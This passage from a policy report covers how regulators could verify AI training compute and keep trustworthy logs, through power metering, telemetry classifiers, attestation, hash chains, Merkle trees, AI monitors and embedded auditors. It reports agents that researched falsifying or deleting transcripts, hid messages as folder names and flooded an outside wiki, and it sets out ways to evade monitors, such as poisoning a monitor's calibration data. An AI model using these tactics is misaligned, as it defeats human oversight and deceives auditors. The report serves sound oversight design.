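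An inspector can use their own electricity meter to look for hidden computing, since every operation uses energy, but the meter could miss some of it because operations use different amounts. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much it could miss in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. On an Nvidia A100, an AI processor from 2020, they measured 19.5 picojoules per operation in the most energy-intensive setting and 0.786 in the least, a 25-fold difference.

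Even if the inspector can confirm that the declared work used one common 16-bit number format, an operation may cost anything from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. A dishonest developer can run its declared work as cheaply as possible while the inspector allows for the expensive case, and spend the difference on hidden operations at about 0.51 picojoules each. The hidden work also has to fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free. Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The largest amount of hidden work that the meter cannot exclude, as a share of the same capacity, is then roughly

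β = the smaller of [h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26] and [2 × (1 − h)].

The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about how much power the machine draws when idle. The 2 accounts for the fact that hidden work can use an 8-bit format that runs twice as fast. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where β is 1.16. In the worst case, the meter cannot rule out more hidden work than the machine could have done in total in the declared format. If the hidden work must also use the 16-bit format, the worst-case β is 0.66.

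These ceilings assume that every uncertain quantity favours the cheat at once, but Kimpson and colleagues also devised a schedule with matching energy use that hid at least 0.41. The ceiling falls to 0.059 when the inspector can re-run the declared work under the observed conditions and every other restriction they considered applies. If that share held for the example cluster, whose peak capacity is 2.6×10²⁶ FLOP a month, the meter could still miss 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

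Reconciliation by hours could begin now, since schedulers already keep the records, and Barnett and colleagues gave data-centre monitoring their highest rating for readiness. Reconciliation works best at catching large, careless omissions. The ten-day cyber run used less than 0.2% of what the example cluster delivers in a month, so no realistic reconciliation would detect it.

### Recognising work by its electrical pattern

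Compute totals don't show whether the work was training or inference, so researchers have tried to recognise training by its physical effects. Inference only runs text forwards through the model, while training also works backwards through it and then updates the weights.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine measurements that Nvidia's GPUs, the most common accelerators, already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and trained a classifier to separate training from everything else, which it did with 98.2% accuracy. They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, and the retrained classifier detected 43–87% of such disguises that it had not seen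 before. Disguised training spread over several GPUs was easier to detect, at a rate of at least 99.6%.

The software also wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. If all 100,000 accelerators in the example were really serving customers, it would wrongly flag roughly 3,000 of them at any moment. An inspector could use the flags to decide where to look, but not as proof.

A company that controls its own machines can also forge measurements that software reports. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings, even for models that were not in its training data. They tried four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28–69%. The most effective one trained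 only a small set of added weights and surrounded each update with long stretches of real inference. The software detected this 48–88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time after they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried an approach better suited to tags. His software learned the pattern of the declared work, rather than that of training, and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training he hid in declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If each of 100,000 accelerators raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would face over 11,000 an hour, so they would need to combine signals across many machines before investigating.

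Kimpson also found a way to defeat the monitor. To set the level at which the alarm sounds, the inspector must first record the declared work on the developer's own hardware. Adding only 18 windows of training to the 340 honest ones in this recording was enough to hide the hardest disguise completely, and the monitor gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recording being made and later test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work. The experiment used one GPU, a model with only 168 million parameters and three kinds of declared work. A large developer would have to declare far more kinds, each with its own recordings.

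In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated this kind of classification in April as deployable in clouds where customers cooperate, but as needing more engineering to withstand deliberate evasion. The autumn probe experiments are encouraging, but each used a single GPU. Even better probes won't distinguish training an agent to break into servers from training it to repair spreadsheets, because both involve the same arithmetic. An electrical signal may therefore expose training that the developer tagged as customer service, but it won't expose cyber training tagged as office work.

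### When training is mostly inference

Even the distinction between training and inference is becoming less useful, because RL consists largely of inference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL training, reports that most of the time goes to generating rollouts, which are the model's attempts at its tasks.

Generation accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP in RL by the earlier estimate, but it needs far more machine time than that share suggests. A model writes one token after another, and the processor must fetch the weights from memory again for each token, so it spends much of its time waiting. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper by the developers of an open language model, reports that the RL run for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 20 groups of machines for generation and 8 for training. The 8 training groups spent 75% of their time waiting for data. Overall, the run used about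 five times as much GPU capacity for inference as for training.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, 2026) points out that rollouts often run on the same software that serves the public. A probe on one of the 20 groups running rollouts would probably report inference, correctly. If a rule's duties applied only to training, a developer could tag these machines as "inference" without quite lying, and the duties would cover only 8 of the 28 groups. They would also miss the more dangerous part of the run, because agents issue commands and contact other computers during rollouts, while the training machines only process the results afterwards.

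Neither probe study recorded any RL runs, and Rahman and Tajdari mention none among their workloads, so the classifiers' accuracy figures may not apply to the kind of training that caused trouble in 2026.

Rollouts also weaken another proposed safeguard. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text a model writes for its users, but not the far larger stream of numbers that machines exchange when they train a model together. Rollouts are mainly text, however, so the group could produce them for a training cluster elsewhere. The slow link would still delay the new weights the group needs after each update, unless the developer was training only a small set of added weights.

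A better tag covers generation and training as one run and records whether any of the model's output will later be used to change a model's weights. A false tag may be detectable from the pattern of work. Gholipour notes that in RL the trainer holds a whole batch of tasks at the start of each round and gives the model many of the same tasks again in later rounds, whereas customers send requests when they choose. The machines that generate rollouts also need new weights far more often than machines serving a finished model. Researchers would have to test whether a probe can detect these differences, particularly when generation and training overlap.

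### Reports from cloud providers

Many developers rent at least some of their machines from cloud providers, which already record for billing how many chips each customer had, of what type, for how long and how they were connected. An auditor can compare these records with the tags. If the developer declared 5,000 chips for 20 days and the provider charged for 8,000, the other 3,000 chips need an explanation. Ansari rates these records as usable now, though reporting by providers has not been tested against customers who try to deceive them.

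A provider can count chips without reading the customer's code, which protects trade secrets but prevents the provider from checking a run's purpose or risk class. Each provider also sees only its own share of the work, so a developer that rents from four companies can stay below a reporting limit at each one unless the providers combine their figures. Rules that make providers verify their customers' identities would help to link the accounts, but Ansari expects these rules to need more work, mainly because providers would have to coordinate.

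Inference is harder to report usefully than training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a training customer typically commits to a long job on many chips, while inference reaches a provider as many small requests, often generated by programs. Existing compute thresholds don't cover inference, so a provider has no agreed total to compare these requests with. Monitoring each request would also intrude much more on users' privacy.

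Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the largest data centres send auditors regular, anonymised usage reports, with inspections added later to check them. He also describes testing whether a chip is idle by sending it a cryptographic puzzle. A late answer suggests that the chip may be busy with undeclared training. The answer doesn't reveal what the chip was computing, so the auditor can only use a late one to decide where to ask questions.

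### Signed statements from hardware

With attestation, hardware reports what a job is running, so people don't have to be relied on to report it. Each chip holds a secret key that its owner should not be able to read. When a job starts, secure hardware computes fingerprints of the program and the model, adds a random number that the auditor has just sent, and signs the result with the key. The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old signed result. The auditor checks the signature against a public key from the manufacturer and compares the fingerprints with the tag.

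For the cyber run, attestation could confirm the base model, the program and the processor-hours without revealing the weights. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect such mechanisms to support reports on the data and training techniques as well. But a fingerprint of a data file proves only that the run used that file. Someone still has to open the file to see whether it contains spreadsheets or attack exercises. A valid attestation from one chip also proves nothing about chips the developer never declared.

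Attestation could make the electrical checks more reliable too. Rahman and Tajdari argue that GPU measurements from a developer's machines can be trusted only if the developer cannot alter the readings at their source, replace them on the way to the inspector, or change the software that interprets them.

Nvidia already sells GPUs with a protected mode that can restrict a machine to approved code, although Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, also has debugging counters that record its operations, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner. Purpose-built meters would need further research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for the new chips to spread widely. By that estimate, if the leading manufacturers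 had started in early 2026, the chips would not have become common before the second half of 2031.

Signatures have no accuracy figure comparable to those for the classifiers, because a signature either matches or it doesn't. The important measure is how hard it is to extract a key or tamper with a chip. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical tampering as an open problem.

### Re-running a sample of the work

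The most intrusive check is to repeat part of the training that the developer declared. The developer keeps checkpoints from throughout a run, together with the code, data and settings. An inspector picks two checkpoints, loads the first, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the second. If the developer declared spreadsheet tasks but trained the model on attack exercises, repeating the declared training should produce different weights.

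Repeating part of a run is the only check that directly tests the run's purpose, because the inspector can read the tasks on which the model trained. It cannot show that nothing else ran, so the inspector also needs reconciliation. The power meter's worst case fell from 1.16 to 0.059, which gives some idea of how much the two can achieve together. The check also takes a lot of computing, since repeating 1% of a month's work on the example cluster would occupy 1,000 accelerators for a month.

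RL is harder to repeat than pre-training. Tiny differences in how machines round numbers can change one word in a rollout, and everything the agent does afterwards may differ. When generation and training overlap, some rollouts also come from an older version of the weights than the one being trained. According to *What Broke & Why*, even a change meant only to speed up generation can alter what a model tends to write. An inspector might do better to repeat only the training on the stored rollouts, and separately test whether the starting model could plausibly have written them. Both sides would have to agree how much honest runs may differ, but a generous allowance makes cheating easier.

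Scher and Thiergart developed the idea for rival states, which would need a data centre that both sides trusted with their secrets. They consider this difficult to achieve. A national regulator has an easier task because it could send inspectors into the developer's own channel, so the weights would never leave. The inspectors would then have to trust the results from the developer's machines or bring their own. For ordinary pre-training, this needs little new technology, so a regulator could try it on a small scale now.

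### The company, the cloud provider and the chip

A company can enforce tagging among its own staff better than any outsider can, because it can read the code and transcripts, knows what each team is working on and can stop a job immediately. The scheduler rules could therefore take effect long before the outside checks are ready. They would prevent many mistakes and some dishonesty by individuals, but they would not stop managers from deliberately leaving a run out of the register.

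A cloud provider is more independent and can cut off a customer's machines. It can also trust its own measurements, because customers control the programs they run but not the hardware or the system underneath. It could therefore use Rahman and Tajdari's classifier without waiting for tamper-resistant chips. But the provider still depends on the developer's business and may be reluctant to accuse one of its largest customers.

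Developers that own their data centres are the hardest case because they are also the provider. Their billing records are internal, and a duty on cloud providers might not apply to them. The rule should cover the owner of any sufficiently large cluster, as the lapsed US reporting duty did. The inspector also needs a total that does not come from the developer. Chip manufacturers know how many accelerators they delivered, and inspectors can count them on site. Barnett and colleagues rated both methods as ready in 2025. The inspector's own meters can add a rough check on how heavily the chips are used.

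Attestation would apply equally to rented and owned machines, which is its main attraction. But it would make the rule depend on a few chip manufacturers, and accelerators bought before the new designs are available would stay in use for years.

For now, a small run tagged with a false purpose on a developer's own machines has a good chance of escaping detection unless it happens to be sampled. The staff who worked on it are the most likely to know about it. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for a wide range of claims, and neither requires new hardware.

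## Keeping a log that can be trusted

Auditors checking a run and investigators examining an accident have to rely largely on the log. The people and agents whose actions it records may have reasons to alter it. In July, agents working on ExploitGym believed the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. The scorer made no such check, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents researched ways to falsify, edit or delete the transcripts. The log therefore has to be protected from the agents as well as from careless or dishonest staff.

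### What to record at each stage

| Stage | Entries | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The tag, the approval and its reasons, the versions of code and data, the starting checkpoint, the sandbox and network settings | What the developer meant to run and who agreed to it |
| During the run | Processor-hours, saved checkpoints and, for each agent, the text it received, its reasoning, its tool calls and their results | What happened, and in what order |
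| After an alert | The alert, who received it and when, what they decided and why, and any pause, restart or override | Who knew about the problem and what they did |
| After the run | Test results, final checkpoints and every later use of the model | Where else the problem may have spread |

The last row covers more than lineage, because one model can also influence another by scoring the other's answers during training. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to easily find all later uses of a misaligned model, so that they can undo the effects.

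Investigators need the tool calls most, because an agent uses them to act on other computers. Each entry should give the agent's identity, the machine and the exact time on a shared clock, which the July transcripts lacked.

A list of commands is still not enough to explain an agent's behaviour. *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a guide from the small firm Darinor, points out that investigators can't tell from ordinary logs what the model saw, why it chose a particular tool or whose authority it acted under. The guide recommends collecting this information in the harness, which handles everything the model is about to read and every tool call before it runs.

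Staff decisions are the next most important thing to log, and they are easily lost because people often make them in a call or a chat message. The log of the 27 June alert would be of little use if it recorded the alert but not the advice that the run could continue. Staff should have to record their reasons when they make a decision, since explanations written after an accident tend to favour the people who wrote them. OpenAI keeps at least some records of this kind. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI will give the evaluation group Apollo Research its records of interventions in training, along with behaviours its monitors flagged.

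### Integrity, completeness and legibility

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the system wrote them. It is complete if it contains everything that belongs in it, and legible if someone can find what matters.

Cryptography secures only a log's integrity. It can reveal that an entry was changed, but not that an event was never recorded. If software records and seals 999 of an agent's 1,000 tool calls, all 999 seals will be valid, and the missing call may be the one that broke into another company. A valid seal also doesn't help anyone understand the entry.

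### Write-once storage, hash chains and Merkle trees

Ordinary logs are easy to alter. FOSS Force's *Beyond Syslog* (2026) notes that an administrator, or an attacker with administrator privileges, can edit or delete log files and database records, and that others may struggle to detect the change later.

Write-once storage is the simplest protection. It accepts new entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting them before a set date, and US securities rules have long recognised it as a method for keeping brokers' records. It works only as long as nobody can override the storage system, so the system's administrators should not also run the channel. An outsider also has to trust those administrators, because the stored files don't show whether somebody has replaced one of them.

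The outsider can check using a hash, which is the same kind of code as the fingerprint of a model's weights but is calculated from a log entry. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 32-byte code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

In a hash chain, software calculates each new code from the new entry and the previous code. In a simplified version, it multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0, and the four entries are 12, 45, 30 and 8. In the right-hand column, someone has changed the second entry from 45 to 46.

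| Entry | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 × 7 + 12 = 12 → **12** | 0 × 7 + 12 = 12 → **12** |
| 2 | 12 × 7 + 45 = 129 → **29** | 12 × 7 + 46 = 130 → **30** |
| 3 | 29 × 7 + 30 = 233 → **33** | 30 × 7 + 30 = 240 → **40** |
| 4 | 33 × 7 + 8 = 239 → **39** | 40 × 7 + 8 = 288 → **88** |

The change alters every later code, so anyone who kept the final code, 39, will notice. With this toy rule, a forger could restore 39 by also changing the last entry from 8 to 59, but no known computer could find such a correction if the log used SHA-256.

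Checking an early entry against the final hash of a long chain requires recalculating every hash after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For example, a tree could be built from four entries in the cyber run: the approval (A), the start (B), the alert (C) and the restart (D).

1. Software hashes each entry to get a, b, c and d.
2. It hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd.
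3. It hashes ab and cd together to get the top hash.

To show that the alert is in the log, the developer gives the auditor C, d and ab. The auditor hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and checks that the result matches the top hash. The two hashes, d and ab, are called an inclusion proof. They let the developer prove that the alert is in the log without showing the auditor the other three entries.

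Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Eight entries need three. For a million entries,

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9, so the proof needs 20 hashes, and 20 × 32 = 640 bytes.

A billion entries would need only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

However, the developer controls the tree. It could change the alert, recalculate every hash above it and offer a valid proof for the altered entry. An auditor who checked that proof against the developer's current top hash would find nothing wrong. The developer should therefore lodge each top hash with an outside party, such as a regulator, as soon as it produces one. If the developer later rewrites the tree, the new top hash will not match the one lodged. Lodging the hash discloses nothing useful about the log's contents, because it is only 32 bytes long.

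The developer can still rewrite anything it has added since it last lodged a top hash, so lodging one every hour is much better than every month, and takes 768 bytes a day. Because the log keeps growing, the developer also needs to show that each new tree contains the old one unchanged, which takes a proof of similar length. If several outsiders receive top hashes, they should compare them, because a dishonest developer could keep two versions of the log.

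### Entries that are false or missing from the start

Some entries in the July transcripts were false when the system recorded them, because agents had disguised what they were doing. Hashing would not have exposed those entries, since a hash only shows whether an entry changed after it was recorded. The best remedy is to record each action in two places, chosen so that no agent can reach both. The harness can record the command the agent requested, the computer running the sandbox can record what ran, and software can flag any difference.

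Anthropic reported in October that it now signs all its internal token traffic, the stream of text going to and from its models, and that a prototype checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. The signatures have so far exposed one very rare and harmless fault. They make it harder for an intruder to alter a model's output before it reaches the log, but a signature on a command doesn't show that the sandbox ran that command and nothing else.

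Missing entries are harder to notice, as a failure at OpenAI shows. The company keeps audit logs for customers who build on its models, recording events such as creating an access key or removing a user. In November 2025 it split a large service into smaller ones, and a missing setting on one of them stopped some of these events from reaching the log. OpenAI had no alarm for a drop in the number of entries, and an unrelated fault had disrupted its other monitoring. It learned of the problem from a customer on 19 February 2026.

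Engineers fixed the setting about two hours after opening the incident, but the details of who had acted in the affected events were permanently lost. An investigator reading the restored log might learn that someone deleted a key, but not who. For some kinds of event, OpenAI could reconstruct only the latest change to each item. No attacker was involved, and a hash chain would have stayed valid throughout the three months.

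OpenAI has since added alarms for unexpected drops in each type of event, and it keeps the actor's details in a second place. A rule could require both, and could also require each source to number its entries so that a skipped number reveals a missing entry. A source with nothing to report should still send a short entry every minute, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it is idle or broken. These measures don't catch a run that the developer deliberately kept off the log; reconciliation is meant to catch those.

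Repairs can also destroy evidence. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, the service agents used to install software. The agents had also been leaving notes for one another there, and the rebuild wiped the notes before the leaders of the response had understood them. A rule should require staff to copy a system's contents before rebuilding it, unless the delay would let an attack continue.

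Sometimes the best surviving record of an agent's actions is held outside the company that runs it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI had not disclosed the episode, and the pages had been deleted, but outside researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. They were lucky, because few of the systems an agent might reach keep such a complete history. Storing copies of the most important log entries outside the company would make such recovery more dependable.

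### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

Both companies want better records than they had in July. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs. In its guidelines of 28 September, the company recommended that developers store agents' transcripts in tamper-proof storage, such as write-once storage accounts. According to The Indian Express, the aim is to make investigations reliable and prevent accidental edits.

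The guidelines cover only RL training, not internal deployment or public release. A rule based on them would also need to cover tests and internal use. Write-once accounts would protect transcripts from agents and most staff, but if OpenAI controls the accounts, outsiders still have to trust OpenAI. Hourly top hashes would remove that need at almost no cost.

Anthropic has a broader plan to keep central logs of all its critical development activities and search them with AI. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic calls this an "eyes on everything" state and aims to move towards it by 1 January 2027. It had set this goal and date by May, and the goal was still open when the company updated the roadmap on 19 October.

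The date has not moved, which is mildly encouraging given that Anthropic has changed other goals on the roadmap. It postponed one security project from May to September, and in October it retired a goal on training oversight after parts of it fell short of the original plan. But the wording of the logging goal is loose. The company decides which activities are critical, and "moving toward" a state is easier than reaching it. A regulator could make the duty firmer by listing the activities and setting a maximum share of missing entries.

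### Half a terabyte a day

Storage is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. Take the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. If each produces 50 tokens a second, and a token takes up 4 bytes, they write

30,000 × 50 × 4 = 6,000,000 bytes a second, or about 5.2×10¹¹ bytes a day.

That is roughly half a terabyte a day and 190 terabytes a year, which would fit on ten 20-terabyte hard drives. The 50 tokens are an assumption, and the figure leaves out the files and web pages that agents read. Even if those took up ten times as much space, the total would be about 6 terabytes a day.

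A badly designed log could be far larger. Software might save a model's whole context, meaning all of its input text, before every action. If each agent has 100,000 tokens in its context and acts every ten seconds, the 30,000 agents would produce over 100 terabytes a day, nearly all of it repeated text. Storing each piece of text once, and saving only a list of hashes for each context, brings the volume back down.

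The main constraint is how much people can read. The same agents write about 130 billion tokens a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 160,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so reading everything would take more than 800,000 people.

Many log entries would look innocent on their own. In July, agents wrote some of their messages as folder names, which a reader could easily mistake for routine use of the software service. In its account of an earlier model that misbehaved on long tasks, OpenAI argues that reviewers must ask what a sequence of actions is working towards, as well as whether each action is allowed. The log should therefore link every entry to its agent, its run and the actions before it, so that nobody has to rebuild the sequence by hand.

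### Reviewing the log with AI

Only AI systems can read this much text, and investigators already depend on them. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in free credits to run models during their inquiry, partly for experiments. The transcripts were very long, and AI agents did much of the analysis, but the investigators describe these agents as often unreliable. The investigators' classifier was so bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that they merged the two categories.

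NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that OpenAI's daily monitoring passes transcripts through several stages. Lightweight software first looks for suspicious patterns inside the model. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If it finds something worrying, an investigating agent examines the whole history and decides whether to involve people. Transcripts from frontier RL runs and from staff use of Codex, the company's coding agent, go straight to the reviewing model.

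A single stage of review would leave too many false alarms for people to check. The example's daily output comes to about 13 million stretches of 10,000 tokens. A reviewer that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would raise 13,000 false alarms a day, and checking them at half an hour each would take more than 800 people. If an investigating agent correctly dismissed 99% of them, 130 would remain, which eight or nine people could handle. But each added stage could also dismiss a real incident.

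OpenAI looks for such mistakes by sending the next reviewer a random 5% of the activity that passes the first stage. If the first stage misses a certain behaviour n times, the chance that the sample contains at least one case is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one case and 90% for 45. Random sampling is therefore likely to catch behaviour that recurs often but unlikely to catch a single escape, and it works only if the reviewer recognises the behaviour.

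Somebody also has to check the reviewers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitors. These checks are useful, but the company designs them and evaluates the results itself.

METR and Redwood Research each placed a researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine its monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses that OpenAI had not found, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. Under agreements signed in November, METR will assess the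 monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

A rule could add some cheaper precautions. The reviewing model should not be a copy of the model under review, because the two may miss the same problems. Staff should read a random sample of the transcripts that the reviewing model passed, and the log should include that model's version, instructions and verdicts. An inspector could also insert staged incidents without warning and count how many reach a person.

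OpenAI's September guidelines advise developers to hide the reasoning in the transcripts from the automatic graders that score models in training. If a grader could penalise suspicious thoughts, the model might learn to leave them out of its reasoning but behave the same way. The log would then be intact and complete but much less informative.

### How long to keep logs, and how to protect them

Developers often discover incidents late, so logs must be kept for a long time. According to Darinor, OpenAI keeps API customers' data for 30 days by default, and keeps none for customers with zero-retention terms. A contractor that tests a model through the API would therefore need its own log. Thirty days would have been too short in 2026. The agents wrote their first note on 12 May, and OpenAI took ten weeks from then to discover their part in the attack. Anthropic took about three months to find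 its earliest intrusion. The six-month retention period in the EU's AI Act would have covered both.

Developers need to keep different log entries for different lengths of time. Tags, approvals, lineage and staff decisions take up little space and may matter for as long as any descendant of the model is in use, so developers could keep them until five years after that use ends. Two years seems reasonable for ordinary transcripts. Developers should keep transcripts connected with an alert until any investigation ends.

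Protecting personal data is a better reason to delete transcripts than saving storage. An agent that reads an email or a customer file copies names and private details into its transcript, and European data protection law generally forbids organisations to keep such data longer than they need it. Because nobody may alter the log, the developer can encrypt each transcript with its own key and destroy the key instead of deleting the transcript. The transcript becomes unreadable, but the hashes still match if the developer built the Merkle tree from the encrypted text. The keys must be kept outside the write-once storage so that they can be destroyed, and an independent officer should approve each destruction to prevent staff from using it to erase evidence.

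Anthropic's experience suggests that the right retention period is hard to settle. The company offers many customers zero retention, but its *Previous goals* states that doing so for everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. It finished an internal study of the problem in March. In May it decided against a new public goal and announced a major project to improve retention for certain future models. Setting a period for high-risk runs should be easier, because the channel is supposed to contain no customer data.

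A central log is also an attractive target for thieves because it may contain working attacks, passwords that agents found, and reasoning that a competitor could use to train its own model. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish only 30 passages of raw reasoning, although their private report had over 100.

Encryption helps only if the keys are stored apart from the log, and requiring two people to unlock a transcript would stop a single dishonest employee. Developers can also split the log by risk class so that one break-in does not expose everything. They can replace each password with a keyed hash, which still lets an investigator see that two agents used the same password. Auditors can usually search the log on the developer's premises instead of taking a copy. The system should log every search and raise an alarm when someone requests thousands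 of transcripts. The AI reviewer is the hardest part to secure because it has to read everything, so its only outward connection should carry short alerts in a fixed format.

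## Auditing, penalties and legal limits

The auditor who reads the log could be an employee, a hired firm, a government official, or a researcher who works inside the company for a few months.

### Who could read the log

Internal auditors are employees who check a company's controls and report to its board instead of to the managers whose work they examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of a model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. Checking tags and logs falls mostly under systems audits. Gomez and colleagues expect the skills of ordinary IT and security auditors to transfer well to this work. They also expect its results to stay valid longer than those of model tests, because logging and access controls change more slowly than models do.

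Internal auditors can see everything and check all year round, but nobody should rely on them to expose a false log that the board wants. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking whether developers complied with their own safety frameworks.

A company usually chooses and pays its outside auditor, and can replace it the next year. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's June proposal for annual audits by private assessors and points out that no certified market of such assessors exists. The audits would test whether a company had followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified. Khan argues that the government might do the work faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier developers to cover.

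ARI proposes that the government's examiners include a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. The examiners would assess whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough, and ARI would never delegate the second judgment to a private firm. It expects the work to eventually outgrow the government's staff. Accredited private verifiers would then share the examinations. In the final phase, the government would assign one of the two verifiers for each area of risk, which would give that verifier less reason to please the developer.

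Officials are independent of the company but subject to political influence. ARI itself complains that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases without specifying its criteria.

| Reader | Independence from the developer | Access | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Low, though it reports to the board | Potentially everything | Permanent staff who can check continuously |
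| Hired auditor | Limited, if the developer chooses and pays | Whatever the contract or statute grants | Few qualified firms so far |
| Embedded evaluator | Depends on funding and the right to publish | Deep, within an agreed scope | Small teams, often for weeks or months |
| Government examiner | High | Legal power to demand records, within constitutional limits | Depends on budgets and hiring |

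Internal auditors could check tags every week, and examiners could test a sample of those results and a sample of runs they pick themselves.

### The pledges of September and what followed

An embedded evaluator works on the developer's premises but for another organisation. In September, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies admit such evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

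The right to publish soon became a point of dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports.

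Earlier practice explains the evaluators' concern. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator with more freedom can publish an unfavorable verdict, as METR (2026) did in a May review, which found that the section on automated research in one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic's arrangement, announced in mid-October, comes close to the original promise. It gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may state publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Employees may talk to the researchers as they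 would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. The last exception could complicate reconciliation because the FLOP formula requires the number of active parameters, although an auditor could still count processor-hours.

METR is the only organisation with employee-level access to Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but may publish freely, while those in the bottom tier need Anthropic's permission to publish.

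OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and their terms are narrower:

- **Apollo Research** will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. It will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, with access to checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records.
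- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

METR's project comes closest to an audit of a run log, because METR can set its own priorities within that run. But thezvi notes that none of the four projects covers such an evaluator's main job, which is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

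Evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff. It also said it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

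Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-level". OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on requests for further access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under that term, it could not have published tests of the research model behind most of July's agents. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

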